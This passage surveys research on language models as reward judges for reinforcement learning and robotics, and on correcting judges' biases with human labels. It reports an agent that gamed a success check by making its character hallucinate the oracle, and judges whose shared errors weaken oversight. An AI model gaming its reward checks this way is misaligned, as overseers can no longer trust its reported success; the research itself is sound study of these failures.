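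Klissarov and colleagues trace much of this to Llama's preference for events that are likely to lead to later progress. The agent earns a reward for opening a door before it knows what is behind it, so it doesn't have to work out much later that opening the door helped. This general knowledge carried over to the game even though Llama never dealt with the controls. But Llama 2 already had a good deal of knowledge about NetHack, and the game came with captions written by its designers, while few robots come with text descriptions of what is happening.

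In the hardest task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Trained on Llama's reward and the task's reward combined, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games, the first real progress on this task without human demonstrations. When the researchers watched it play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. Other monsters then appeared to it in random forms, and when one looked like the oracle, the program recorded a success.

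The error was in the mechanical check, not in Llama's judgment, but an agent trained on the task reward alone never found the trick because finding it required survival skills learned from Llama's reward. When the researchers reworded Llama's prompt without really changing its meaning, the agent learned to go down and look for the oracle instead.

Researchers have also described the positions of robots and objects to language models as text. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models*, Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave a small open model the coordinates of a simulated gripper and nearby objects before and after a movement. The model could use a program to find the distance between any two objects. It then labelled the movement good or bad, which added 1 to the reward or subtracted 1. The trained arm pushed the right buttons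 in 70.3% of trials, compared with 41.6% without this feedback, and took an umbrella out of its stand in 68.7%, compared with 26.1%. Because the comparison was with no feedback, a plain reward for moving closer to the button might have helped as much.

Comparing two whole stretches of movement is harder, at least early in training, when both are usually bad. One attempt might drift upwards and the other to the left, with neither getting near the button. Here, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* that GPT-4o-mini's choices matched those of a hand-written reward only 58.2% of the time. Asking about each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory answers raised agreement to 64.8%.

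They then had the model write out a better path from the same starting point and paired it with the better of the two real attempts. The path didn't have to be physically possible, because only the reward model learned from it. Agreement rose to 72.3%, largely because the policy improved and its attempts became easier to tell apart. On eight simulated tasks, the final policies did about as well overall as policies trained on labels from the hand-written reward, though some took longer to train. In effect, GPT-4o-mini supplied demonstrations of where the arm should go, and reinforcement learning found the motor commands to move it there.

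### Judging from pictures

Coordinates describe a button well but a crumpled cloth badly, so *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text. A person states the goal in one sentence. While the agent practises, a program picks random pairs of images from its attempts and shows them to the vision-language model, which first describes how well each image meets the goal. Given a second prompt, the model then labels which image meets the goal better, or labels the pair as having no clear difference. The program discards pairs with no clear difference, trains a reward model on the rest, and recalculates the rewards for all the agent's stored experience each time the reward model changes.

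Asking the model to compare two images worked better than asking the same model to score single images from 0 to 1 on all seven simulated tasks. When the task was to open a drawer, nearly every image apparently scored 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. Comparing images can still show which of two failed attempts came closer to opening the drawer.

On six of the tasks, the policies did at least as well as policies trained on labels computed from the benchmark's own reward function. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the benchmark's designers had also rewarded grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

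The researchers had to work around limits in the models' vision. In the three tasks with a robot arm, they made the arm transparent so that the model would focus on the object, which is easy in a simulator but requires image editing in a real kitchen. They switched to GPT-4V for the cloth task because Gemini Pro, which they used for the other tasks, judged the cloth poorly. Tu and colleagues also point out that a still image doesn't show whether an arm is approaching an object or moving away.

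Those models are now several generations old, but later work has built on the method. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the robot's policy directly on the model's preferences, much as DPO does for language models.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward function and leave the scoring to a program. In *Eureka*, GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and wrote a reward function in Python. One example concerns a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. After revision, the function was

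$$
R = 0.5\,e^{-30\,d_{\text{rot}}} + 0.3\,e^{-10\,d_{\text{finger}}} - 0.2\,p ,
$$

where $d_{\text{rot}}$ measures how far the object is from the target orientation, $d_{\text{finger}}$ is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and $p$ is a penalty related to fast spinning. Reducing $d_{\text{rot}}$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the first term from 0.02 to 0.37, so the hand earns more as it gets closer and doesn't have to hit the target by luck.

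GPT-4's first attempts at a reward function were often poor and sometimes didn't run, so Ma and colleagues had it write 16 candidates. They trained a policy with each one that ran and measured how well the policies did the task. GPT-4 then received the best candidate and a record of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. For example, if one term had stayed flat, GPT-4 could rescale or replace it. They ran five rounds from each of five fresh starts, for up to 400 training runs per task.

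The tests covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. According to the abstract, GPT-4's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of tasks, but in the detailed results they were equal or better on 24 of the 29, which is also 83%. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. But GPT-4 had hundreds of training runs in which to find its best reward, while the human rewards stayed as published.

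Much of Eureka's success comes from this search rather than from what GPT-4 had read. When Ma and colleagues withheld the record of the individual terms and gave GPT-4 only the measure of success, average performance on the nine tasks from one benchmark fell by 28.6%. Some of the best rewards were even negatively correlated with the experts' rewards, tending to be high where the experts' were low. Rewards were judged by whether the resulting policy did the task rather than by GPT-4's opinion of them, so its mistakes got corrected in a way that an ordinary judge's don't.

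This correction needs a measure of success, which people had written for each task. If the measure leaves something out, the reward may leave it out too. In an alternative that Ma and colleagues tested, a person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and described in words what to change. The resulting gait was slower but looked safer and steadier, and most of 20 users preferred it to the one trained on the automatic measure.

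Later work searches differently. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidate rewards in a tree, so that a new one can draw on several earlier attempts instead of only the latest best one, and reports better policies than earlier methods of this kind. The training runs still make the method hard to use on physical robots, which can't practise thousands of times faster than real time. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) removes these runs by having the language model revise the robot's control program after a single trial. Adapting to a new task then takes far fewer resources, but peak performance is lower.

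### Choosing which actions to copy

A language model can help improve a policy trained on demonstrations that people have already recorded. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues started with policies that copied existing demonstrations, had them attempt further tasks, and converted the policies' observations into text. They gave GPT-4 up to 20 steps at a time, and it listed the ones that had helped. When the task was to put a clean slice of lettuce in the fridge, taking the lettuce to the sink counted as productive, but cooking it did not.

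A smaller model learned to predict these verdicts, so GPT-4 was no longer needed. The policy then attempted more tasks, the smaller model marked its productive actions, and the policy trained to imitate those actions and the original demonstrations. This method uses no reward, because the feedback only selects which actions to imitate. The table gives the share of new tasks completed.

| | Kitchen tasks | Science experiments | Finding a place from street images |
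|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 acting by itself, without examples | 3.0% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Copying demonstrations | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Also copying actions GPT-4 suggested | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| Also copying the policy's own productive actions | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| After one round of practice in the new settings | 74.6% | 49.3% | 62.8% |
| After two rounds | 76.5% | 50.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-4 could hardly do these tasks, and copying its suggested actions made the policy worse on two of the three, but its judgments of which actions were useful improved the policy on all three. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a useful action in an environment where it can't act well itself. Part of the difference, though, arose because Zhong and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of words from GPT-4. A list of step numbers is short, so the judgments could cover many more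 steps than the suggestions.

Feedback from the original training settings added only one to two points. Most of the gain came when the policy practised in new kitchens or streets, for which nobody had recorded demonstrations. Learning from situations the policy reaches itself should also reduce the compounding errors that come from only copying demonstrations. But the policy can copy only productive actions that it already sometimes takes, so a person may still have to demonstrate a step it never tries. The study didn't test whether spending the same money on extra demonstrations would have helped more.

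The translation into text seems to have worked worst for the street images. A program described these by matching parts of each picture to phrases from the instructions. The small model's predictions of GPT-4's verdicts scored 93.2 out of 100 for kitchens and 83.7 for science experiments, but only 43.9 for streets.

### Paying less for uncertain verdicts

Whittingham's robot got the same reward whether GPT-4o-mini's approval was firm or a lucky guess. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, make the reward depend on how consistently the model answers. They show a language model two consecutive states of the environment, such as a character's position before and after a move, and ask several times which is closer to the goal. From the answers they train a function $\sigma(s)$ that scores each state $s$. If the model prefers the later state in a share $p$ of its answers,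 the loss for that pair is lowest when

$$
\sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.
$$

When the model contradicts itself half the time, $p$ is 0.5 and the two scores are equal. With 60% agreement the difference is about 0.4, and with 90% it is about 2.2. Other methods pay the agent the score itself. Lin and colleagues pay the change in score:

$$
r(s_t) = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1}).
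$$

A move that the language model can't assess therefore earns nothing, instead of pushing the agent in an arbitrary direction. The function $\sigma$ is called a *potential* because it works like height on a hill, where the agent gains reward by climbing and loses it by going back down. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to $\sigma(s_T)-\sigma(s_0)$, so walking back and forth gains nothing. If the agent received the score itself at every step, it could keep collecting reward by standing still in a fairly good place. But the total doesn't depend on how long the agent takes, so the researchers also reduce later rewards or subtract a small penalty at each step to encourage it to finish sooner.

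They tested the method on simulated robots and on small mazes with keys and locked doors. In the mazes, where they could compute the right answers, GPT-4 ranked at least 98% of state pairs correctly, while the small Llama 3 8B ranked only 54% to 69% correctly. With one answer per pair from a weak model, the agent didn't solve the mazes with locked doors. In another test, the researchers made their own labels with 60% accuracy, and ten labels per pair raised the agent's performance from zero to nearly the best possible.

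Arithmetic helps explain this. With one answer per pair, 40% of the labels are wrong, and training treats every label as certain. With ten independent answers, the majority is wrong for only 17% of pairs and tied for another 20%, which earn no reward. Most of the wrong majorities are narrow, so they produce small rewards.

However, the mistakes in that test were random, and repetition can remove random mistakes. If GPT-4o-mini takes a bloodstain for a spill every time, $p$ is 1 and the robot gets a large reward for killing the cat. Current judges mostly repeat their verdicts when asked again at a temperature of zero, so their consistency is weak evidence that they have interpreted a scene correctly. One of the robot tasks had a similar problem. When prompted to compare a hopping robot's speed in consecutive states, the weaker models rewarded going ever faster, although the robot only had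 to move forward without falling. In that task, using the score directly as the reward worked better than using the change in score.

### Real robots

Most of these results come from simulators, which provide exact positions, clean images and easy practice. The most direct test on physical robots is *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 vision-language models scored robots' progress from 1 to 5 in videos of 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. No model did well across all tasks.

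The researchers also trained two small models for the purpose. Existing collections of robot videos show mostly successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by pairing a video with an instruction the robot didn't carry out or by cutting the video short. The two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, came first and fourth in the ranking, ahead of some much bigger general models.

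They then trained real robots with different sources of reward. Rewards from the 8-billion-parameter model produced better policies than those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, but human rewards produced the best policies. In the summarising experiments, by contrast, AI and human feedback performed equally well.

The supervisor's accuracy also seemed to matter more here. In simulated tests, *RoboReward* found a 0.83 correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. One reason may be that a robot is rewarded for a concrete result, such as a cup on a shelf, so a wrong score more often means a failed task than a difference of taste.

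Some researchers doubt that general models can guide a robot's movements closely. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) argues that their scores are useful for coarse judgments but can jump between nearly identical moments, which misleads a policy that learns from small changes in reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instruction can make vision-language models give contradictory rewards for the same movement, much as rewording the prompt did in Whittingham's project. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), however, feedback from such models corrected several kinds of failure on physical robots.

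Specialised reward models reduce these problems but often require human demonstrations again. According to *Beyond Pixels*, one method needed more than 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks such as folding a T-shirt, and another needed demonstrations of 20 tasks in the robot's own surroundings. The method in *Beyond Pixels* learns a reward from a handful of demonstrations and applies it to variations of the task without further training. People who once recorded demonstrations for a policy to copy may now record them so that a reward model can detect success.

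People still do the final check, even with stronger language models. In *RoboBuilder* (November 2026), coding agents running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other recent models designed robots and proposed corrections to the simulator. The corrections had to pass an automatic test, but the researchers built the robots themselves and decided from video whether each one worked.

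## Systematic errors and their correction with human labels

Anyone who looks at Whittingham's pictures can see that GPT-4o-mini mistook a bloodstain for a spill. A judge's errors about text are harder to spot, particularly its biases, because an error that recurs in the same direction looks like a consistent standard. Researchers expose these biases by changing something such as the length or author of the answers while keeping their quality the same.

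A developer who knows that a judge is biased can buy some human labels and use them to correct the bias. This works better than adding the human labels to the judge's, but it often saves less human work than one might expect from the judge's low price.

### Longer answers and answers that look thorough

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges reward length for its own sake, using answers of known quality. Each answer contained a fixed number of statements, each true or false, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. The researchers left some answers terse and padded others with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information. Each set contained 30 answers, five of them entirely correct, and each judge compared every pair in both orders.

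| Judge | Correct answers among the judge's top five | The same, after a correction for elaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 100% |

The cheap judges ranked answers partly by presentation, while the strong ones hardly did. But the strongest judges ranked only one to three sets each, and the correct answers were easy to distinguish from the rest, so a mild bias would not have shown up in the top five.

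In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content and the formatted answer in every pair that differed only in formatting. But it marked answers down when the extra words were obvious filler. "Length bias" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since the judge favors what looks like substance. This may be one reason Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict.

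It seems natural to estimate the bias from the judge's own verdicts and subtract it. Xu and colleagues proved that this can't be done without a further assumption. Let $\theta_a$ be the quality of answer $a$, and let $x_a$ be 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 if it is terse. The judge prefers $a$, shown first, to $b$ with probability

$$
\sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b + c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa\big),
$$

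where $c$ is the judge's taste for elaboration and $\kappa$ its preference for whichever answer comes first. Now raise the quality of every elaborated answer by some amount $\delta$ and lower $c$ by the same amount. Every probability stays as it was. The verdicts fit a judge that overrates elaboration exactly as well as a world in which elaborated answers are better, and when the researchers collected 26 times as many comparisons, they learned nothing more about which was true.

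A correction based on the verdicts alone therefore has to assume that elaboration is unrelated to quality. That assumption held for the artificial answers, but it often fails for real ones. On a collection of machine-written news summaries, people also tended to rate longer summaries higher, and correcting for length lowered the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. Lee's "equal length" win rates have the same weakness, because the adjustment removes the longer summaries' entire advantage, including the part that came from covering more of the post.

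One solution is to show the judge a terse and an elaborated version of the same content. The two versions are equal in quality, so any preference that remains after swapping their order must come from the elaboration. The other solution is to collect labels from a trusted source. Xu and colleagues used pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which some of the worse answers were designed to look attractive. In one group of these pairs, the longer answer was better in 13% of cases, but GPT-4o-mini chose it in 40%. A correction fitted to the human labels raised the judge's agreement with them from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs from the same benchmark, where length was a reasonable indicator of quality, the correction changed almost nothing.

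Trusted labels are also useful for deciding whether to apply a correction. The researchers applied theirs only if it did not reduce agreement with a small trusted sample. With 40 trusted comparisons per set of answers, they applied it in 59% of the cases where it would have helped and in none where it would have hurt.

### Favouring its own work

The bias usually called self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than an independent standard supports. A judge that often chooses its own answer doesn't necessarily have this bias, because its answer may be better.

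*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the best-known early study of self-preference in language models. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge news summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people. The models recognised their own summaries more often than chance and rated them above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to recognise their own writing better, self-preference increased as recognition improved. This suggests that recognition partly causes self-preference, though the training might have changed both separately.

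In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on 90 answers by programming students, and nine teaching assistants wrote 270 messages of their own. Human experts rated o1's feedback higher on average than the assistants', so a judge that preferred it would have been right. But o1 also showed self-preference: when it acted as the judge, it rated its own feedback even higher than the experts did.

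Self-preference matters most when a developer compares different models or collects training pairs from several of them. In ordinary RLAIF, the policy writes both responses, so a judge that is a different model has written neither. It can still favour the response closer to what it would have written, or one containing a mistake it would have made.

### Judges and policies that make the same mistakes

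In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap and whether a judge favours models whose mistakes resemble its own. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers adjusted for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. They defined chance agreement as the agreement expected between independent models with the same accuracy.

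Suppose that two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on 3%, which makes 52%. If they really agree on 76%, their similarity is $(0.76-0.52)/(1-0.52) = 0.5$. (The full measure also takes in the probability each model gives to every option.)

Nine language models judged, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered thousands of difficult questions correctly in free text. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen and 67% of those from a much larger Llama, although the small Qwen got only 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama got 51%. Across all models, a judge's marks had an average correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the model it was marking. Part of that correlation is legitimate,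 because a good judge resembles good models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 for the nine judges.

A language model judging without an answer key relies on its own answer, so it accepts a wrong answer when it would make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied a simple case of this by using one model's answers as the key to grade other models. Every judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

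With a judge of this kind, a policy's score can fall as the policy improves. Suppose the judge answers 80% of questions correctly, and the policy answers those and another 10% correctly. The judge marks the 80% as right and the extra 10% as wrong. Both models are wrong on the remaining 10%, but they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions, so the policy gets credit for another 6% of the total and scores 86%. If the policy then learns half of the answers it was missing, its true accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but its score falls to 83%.

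In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that, on questions with two possible answers, a judge ranks models in exactly the wrong order if every model is right wherever the judge is right. In practice, models get some questions wrong that the judge gets right, and a judge that reads a model's argument can revise its answer, unlike a fixed answer key. Even so, a policy in training is likely to get the least credit for knowledge its judge lacks.

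The 60% in that example comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if their mistakes were random. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, they compared 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models.

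Some of these shared mistakes are errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had agreed on an answer marked wrong. In six cases the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of their remaining "mistakes", and this alone would make the best models look more alike. Faulty questions probably don't account for most of the overlap, since many of the models tested were wrong far more often than a reputable answer key is.

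### Adding more judges

A vote among judges won't remove the mistakes they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For each of 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could have picked out that model without already knowing the answer.

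*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. By the formula used for Kohli's panel, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that above 1.3. For human forecasters the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters. Forecasting exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an unlikely event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. But Kohli's nine judges only had to read pairs of sentences, and they were still worth only about two independent votes.

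Panels of judges help against biases that point in different directions. Among the judges that Xu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek's chat model strongly favored the second answer and a small Qwen model the first, so their biases would partly cancel. Showing a single judge the answers in both orders also offsets this bias. To correct a mistaken belief that most models learned from the same internet text, the developer needs a different source of information, such as a reference answer, a mechanical check or a person who knows the subject.

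### What a policy picks up from its supervisor

A policy can also pick up its supervisor's peculiarities. Two 2025 results have made developers wary of this, but both come mainly from experiments in which one model copied another's text.

Developers often use one model to write training answers and then use the same model, or a relative of it, to grade the student trained on them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the resulting bias in *Preference Leakage*. They trained small models on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama and found that each judge favoured students trained on its own answers or on those of a model from the same family. The students had picked up features of style and format that the judge favoured. The effect was much smaller when students learned from preference pairs with DPO than when they were fine-tuned to imitate answers, so the bias comes chiefly from copying text.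 It distorts the evaluation of a finished model even if no judge took part in its training. One example is the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, in which GPT-4 wrote some of the demonstrations and did the final scoring.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained another copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed through filtered numbers in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models, which suggests that the lists contain statistical traces of the first model's parameters rather than a hidden message that a reader could decode.

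In these experiments the student learned to reproduce every token of the teacher's output. A judge in RLAIF passes on much less information. It chooses between two responses that the policy wrote, and a plain choice carries at most one bit, though a soft label carries more. Recorded as plain choices, the 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries would fit into about 11 kilobytes. The judge can also reinforce only what already appears in the policy's responses. But a consistent preference, such as one for elaborate answers, takes very little information to convey, so the policy can easily learn it from thousands of comparisons.

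The danger that Cloud and colleagues describe therefore applies most directly when the policy imitates a supervising model's output. This happens in one stage of Constitutional AI, where a fresh model learns from answers that a related model has revised, and in on-policy distillation, where the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token.

Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity affects what a student gains. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in a task, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy started at 75.1%. Their supervisors scored 4.1 points above that, and the students scored 7.4 points above it after training. Students gained most on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from the supervisor's, and a weaker link remained after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy. The students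 learned the labels as answers, so this experiment is also closer to copying than to judging a policy's attempts. The result still gives a developer a reason to choose a supervisor unlike the policy.

### Subtracting the judge's bias

The simplest way to use a few human labels is to add them to the judge's and train on everything. Lee and colleagues tried this for summaries, and the policy did no better than one trained on the human labels alone. When the human labels are few, they barely change the combined data. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 80% of them, while people label 500 pairs and pick the longer answer in 57%. The longer answer wins in 78.9% of the combined data, so the policy learns almost exactly the judge's preference for longer answers.

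Xia and colleagues developed a better way to use the labels in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. Their main method has four steps and changes the loss in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on labelled pairs without a reward model.

1. The judge labels a large set of $N$ pairs.
2. People label a small set of $n$ pairs, and the judge labels the same pairs.
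3. For the policy in training, a program computes the loss on the small set twice, once with the judge's labels and once with the people's. The difference estimates how far the judge's bias distorts the loss.
4. The program subtracts that difference from the loss on the large set, and training minimises the result.

If $\ell(\pi;\text{label})$ is the loss of policy $\pi$ on one pair, $\hat z$ the judge's label and $z$ the human one, the corrected loss is

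$$
\frac1N\sum_{\text{large set}} \ell(\pi;\hat z)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{small set}} w\,\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z)-\ell(\pi;z)\big].
$$

The weight $w$ is 1 if the same model wrote the responses in both sets.

Suppose, in the same example, that the judge picked the longer answer in 82% of the 500 shared pairs, by chance slightly more than in the large set. We can compare three policies on these pairs. The first favours the longer answer in every pair by a score gap of 1, the second is neutral, and the third favours the shorter answer by 1. For the first and third, as in the earlier reward model example, the loss on a pair is 0.31 if the label agrees with the policy's preference and 1.31 if it doesn't. The neutral policy's loss is always 0.69.

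| Policy | Judge's labels, 10,000 pairs | Judge's labels, 500 shared pairs | Human labels, 500 shared pairs | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours longer answers | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.51 − (0.49 − 0.74) = 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Favours shorter answers | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 1.11 − (1.13 − 0.88) = 0.86 |

The policy that favours longer answers has the lowest loss with the judge's labels alone, but the neutral policy has the lowest loss after the correction. Neither policy is quite the best possible. The corrected loss is equivalent to one in which the longer answer wins $80 - (82-57) = 55\%$ of the time, so it is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2$. With the judge's labels alone, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.4$.

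The judge's verdicts on the large set of 10,000 pairs are still useful, because they show that the small sample contained slightly too many good long answers. Human labels alone would have put the share at 57%. The more often the judge and people agree, the less the difference between them varies from sample to sample, and the fewer human labels the correction needs. In Xia and colleagues' theory, the number of labels needed is proportional to the rate of disagreement.

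To simulate a judge, they randomly reversed 40% of the labels in existing datasets and restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. The table gives win rates at low temperature. For film reviews, the opponent was the model before preference training, and for the other tasks it was a reference answer from the dataset.

| Task | Before preference training | All labels mixed | Corrected loss | All labels correct |
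|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak model | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the performance lost to the wrong labels. But the first three rows used labels reversed at random, which adds noise rather than bias and is easier to correct. The last row is a more realistic test, in which a small Qwen model did the labelling and a much larger Qwen model stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs, about as often as Lee's smallest judge agreed with human raters. The correction closed about three-fifths of the gap in results between mixed and correct labels. The larger Qwen model also did the final scoring, so this test involved no human judgment.

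Xia and colleagues didn't report a more useful comparison, with a policy trained on only the correct fifth of the labels using this method's ordinary loss. Their experiments show that correcting the judge's bias works better than ignoring it, but not how much the judge's labels helped beyond the human ones.

The method is also sensitive to errors in individual human labels. With 10,000 judge labels and 500 human ones, a disagreement on a shared pair counts as much as 20 ordinary labels, so one careless rater can distort the correction considerably. If the human-labelled responses come from a different model, the weight $w$ must also correct for that by counting a pair more when the current model is more likely to write it. These weights become extreme for long texts. If each of 200 tokens is only 1% more likely under the current model, the whole response is about seven times as likely, and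 a pair of such responses gets a weight of more than 50. The tests with reversed labels avoided this problem because the shared pairs were a random sample of the same data.

### A limit on the saving

Developers need human labels to measure a policy as well as to train it, and there is a proven limit to how many labels a judge can save in measurement. Dorner and colleagues studied the same kind of correction in its simplest form. Experts check a random sample of a model's answers, and a judge marks those answers and many more. The average difference between the judge's and the experts' marks on the sample is then used to correct the judge's average on the rest.

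Let $s$ be the true verdict on an answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the expert labels can be worth at most

$$
\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}
$$

times their number. Now suppose that the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right. Dorner and colleagues proved that $\rho^2$ is then at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

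When a model is nearly always right, a judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still provide little information about where the model fails. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the judge passes 87% of the model's correct answers and catches 67% of its wrong ones. Then 85% of the verdicts are right. But the judge rejects 18.4% of all answers, and correct answers make up 11.7 of those percentage points and real mistakes only 6.7, so nearly two-thirds of the rejections are false alarms. The squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth is 0.17, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs about 825 with it.

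The theorem assumes that both verdicts are yes or no, that the experts' sample is random, and that the method gives the right answer on average whatever the judge's bias. A version for graded scores gives the same limit of two for the standard correction. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. A developer can therefore save much more when a task is easier to check than to do, or when a strong judge marks a weak model. In tests on two benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

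The theorem concerns evaluation, specifically estimating one model's average score. It doesn't limit how good a policy a developer can train on a judge's labels, and it doesn't contradict the theory behind the corrected loss. Preference labels also differ from right and wrong answers, because each response in a pair may win about half the time. If it does, and the judge favors neither side overall, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one. The same formula then gives the following factors for estimating a win rate.

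| Judge's agreement with people | Value of each human label, with unlimited verdicts from the judge |
|---|---|
| 62.7% (Lee's smallest judge) | 1.07 |
| 78.0% (Lee's largest judge) | 1.46 |
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5.3 |

The theorem's condition doesn't hold here, and a very good judge greatly reduces the number of human labels needed. But at the agreement rates common for human preferences, the reduction is still less than the theorem's factor of two.

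The limit matters for training mainly because a developer has to keep checking whether the policy is really improving. If an expert check of 1,000 answers costs $28,000, adding a judge no better than the policy can reduce that to $14,000 at best. Skipping the experts isn't safe either, because a judge that agrees with them on 85% of answers can still overstate or understate a model's score by 15 points, and the error can differ between models.

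### Sending difficult cases to people

Experts who label a random sample spend much of their time on answers that the judge would have marked correctly. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, proposed sending people only the pairs of answers where a human label helps most. They collected human and model labels for about 10,000 pairs and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two. They used the results to fit a model that predicts how well a reward model will perform if people label a given selection of pairs. A program then searches for the selection with the best predicted performance.

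Reward models trained on the chosen mixture of human and model labels did better on a standard benchmark than those trained on either kind alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The benefit of mixing is consistent with Lee's disappointing result for mixed labels if it depends on which pairs people label and which the model labels. However, the benchmark tests reward models, and a better reward model doesn't always train a better policy.

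*RLTHF*, the Microsoft study that gained little from recycling a judge's labels, got better results by adding human labels. The researchers trained a reward model on the judge's labels, used its scores to find pairs that the judge had probably got wrong, and replaced those labels with human ones. They report reaching the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. However, the fully human-labelled dataset they used for comparison was one in which a reward model had reversed up to a quarter of people's recorded choices, so the result is better evidence that the method can match a cleaned-up dataset than that it can replace people's own judgments.

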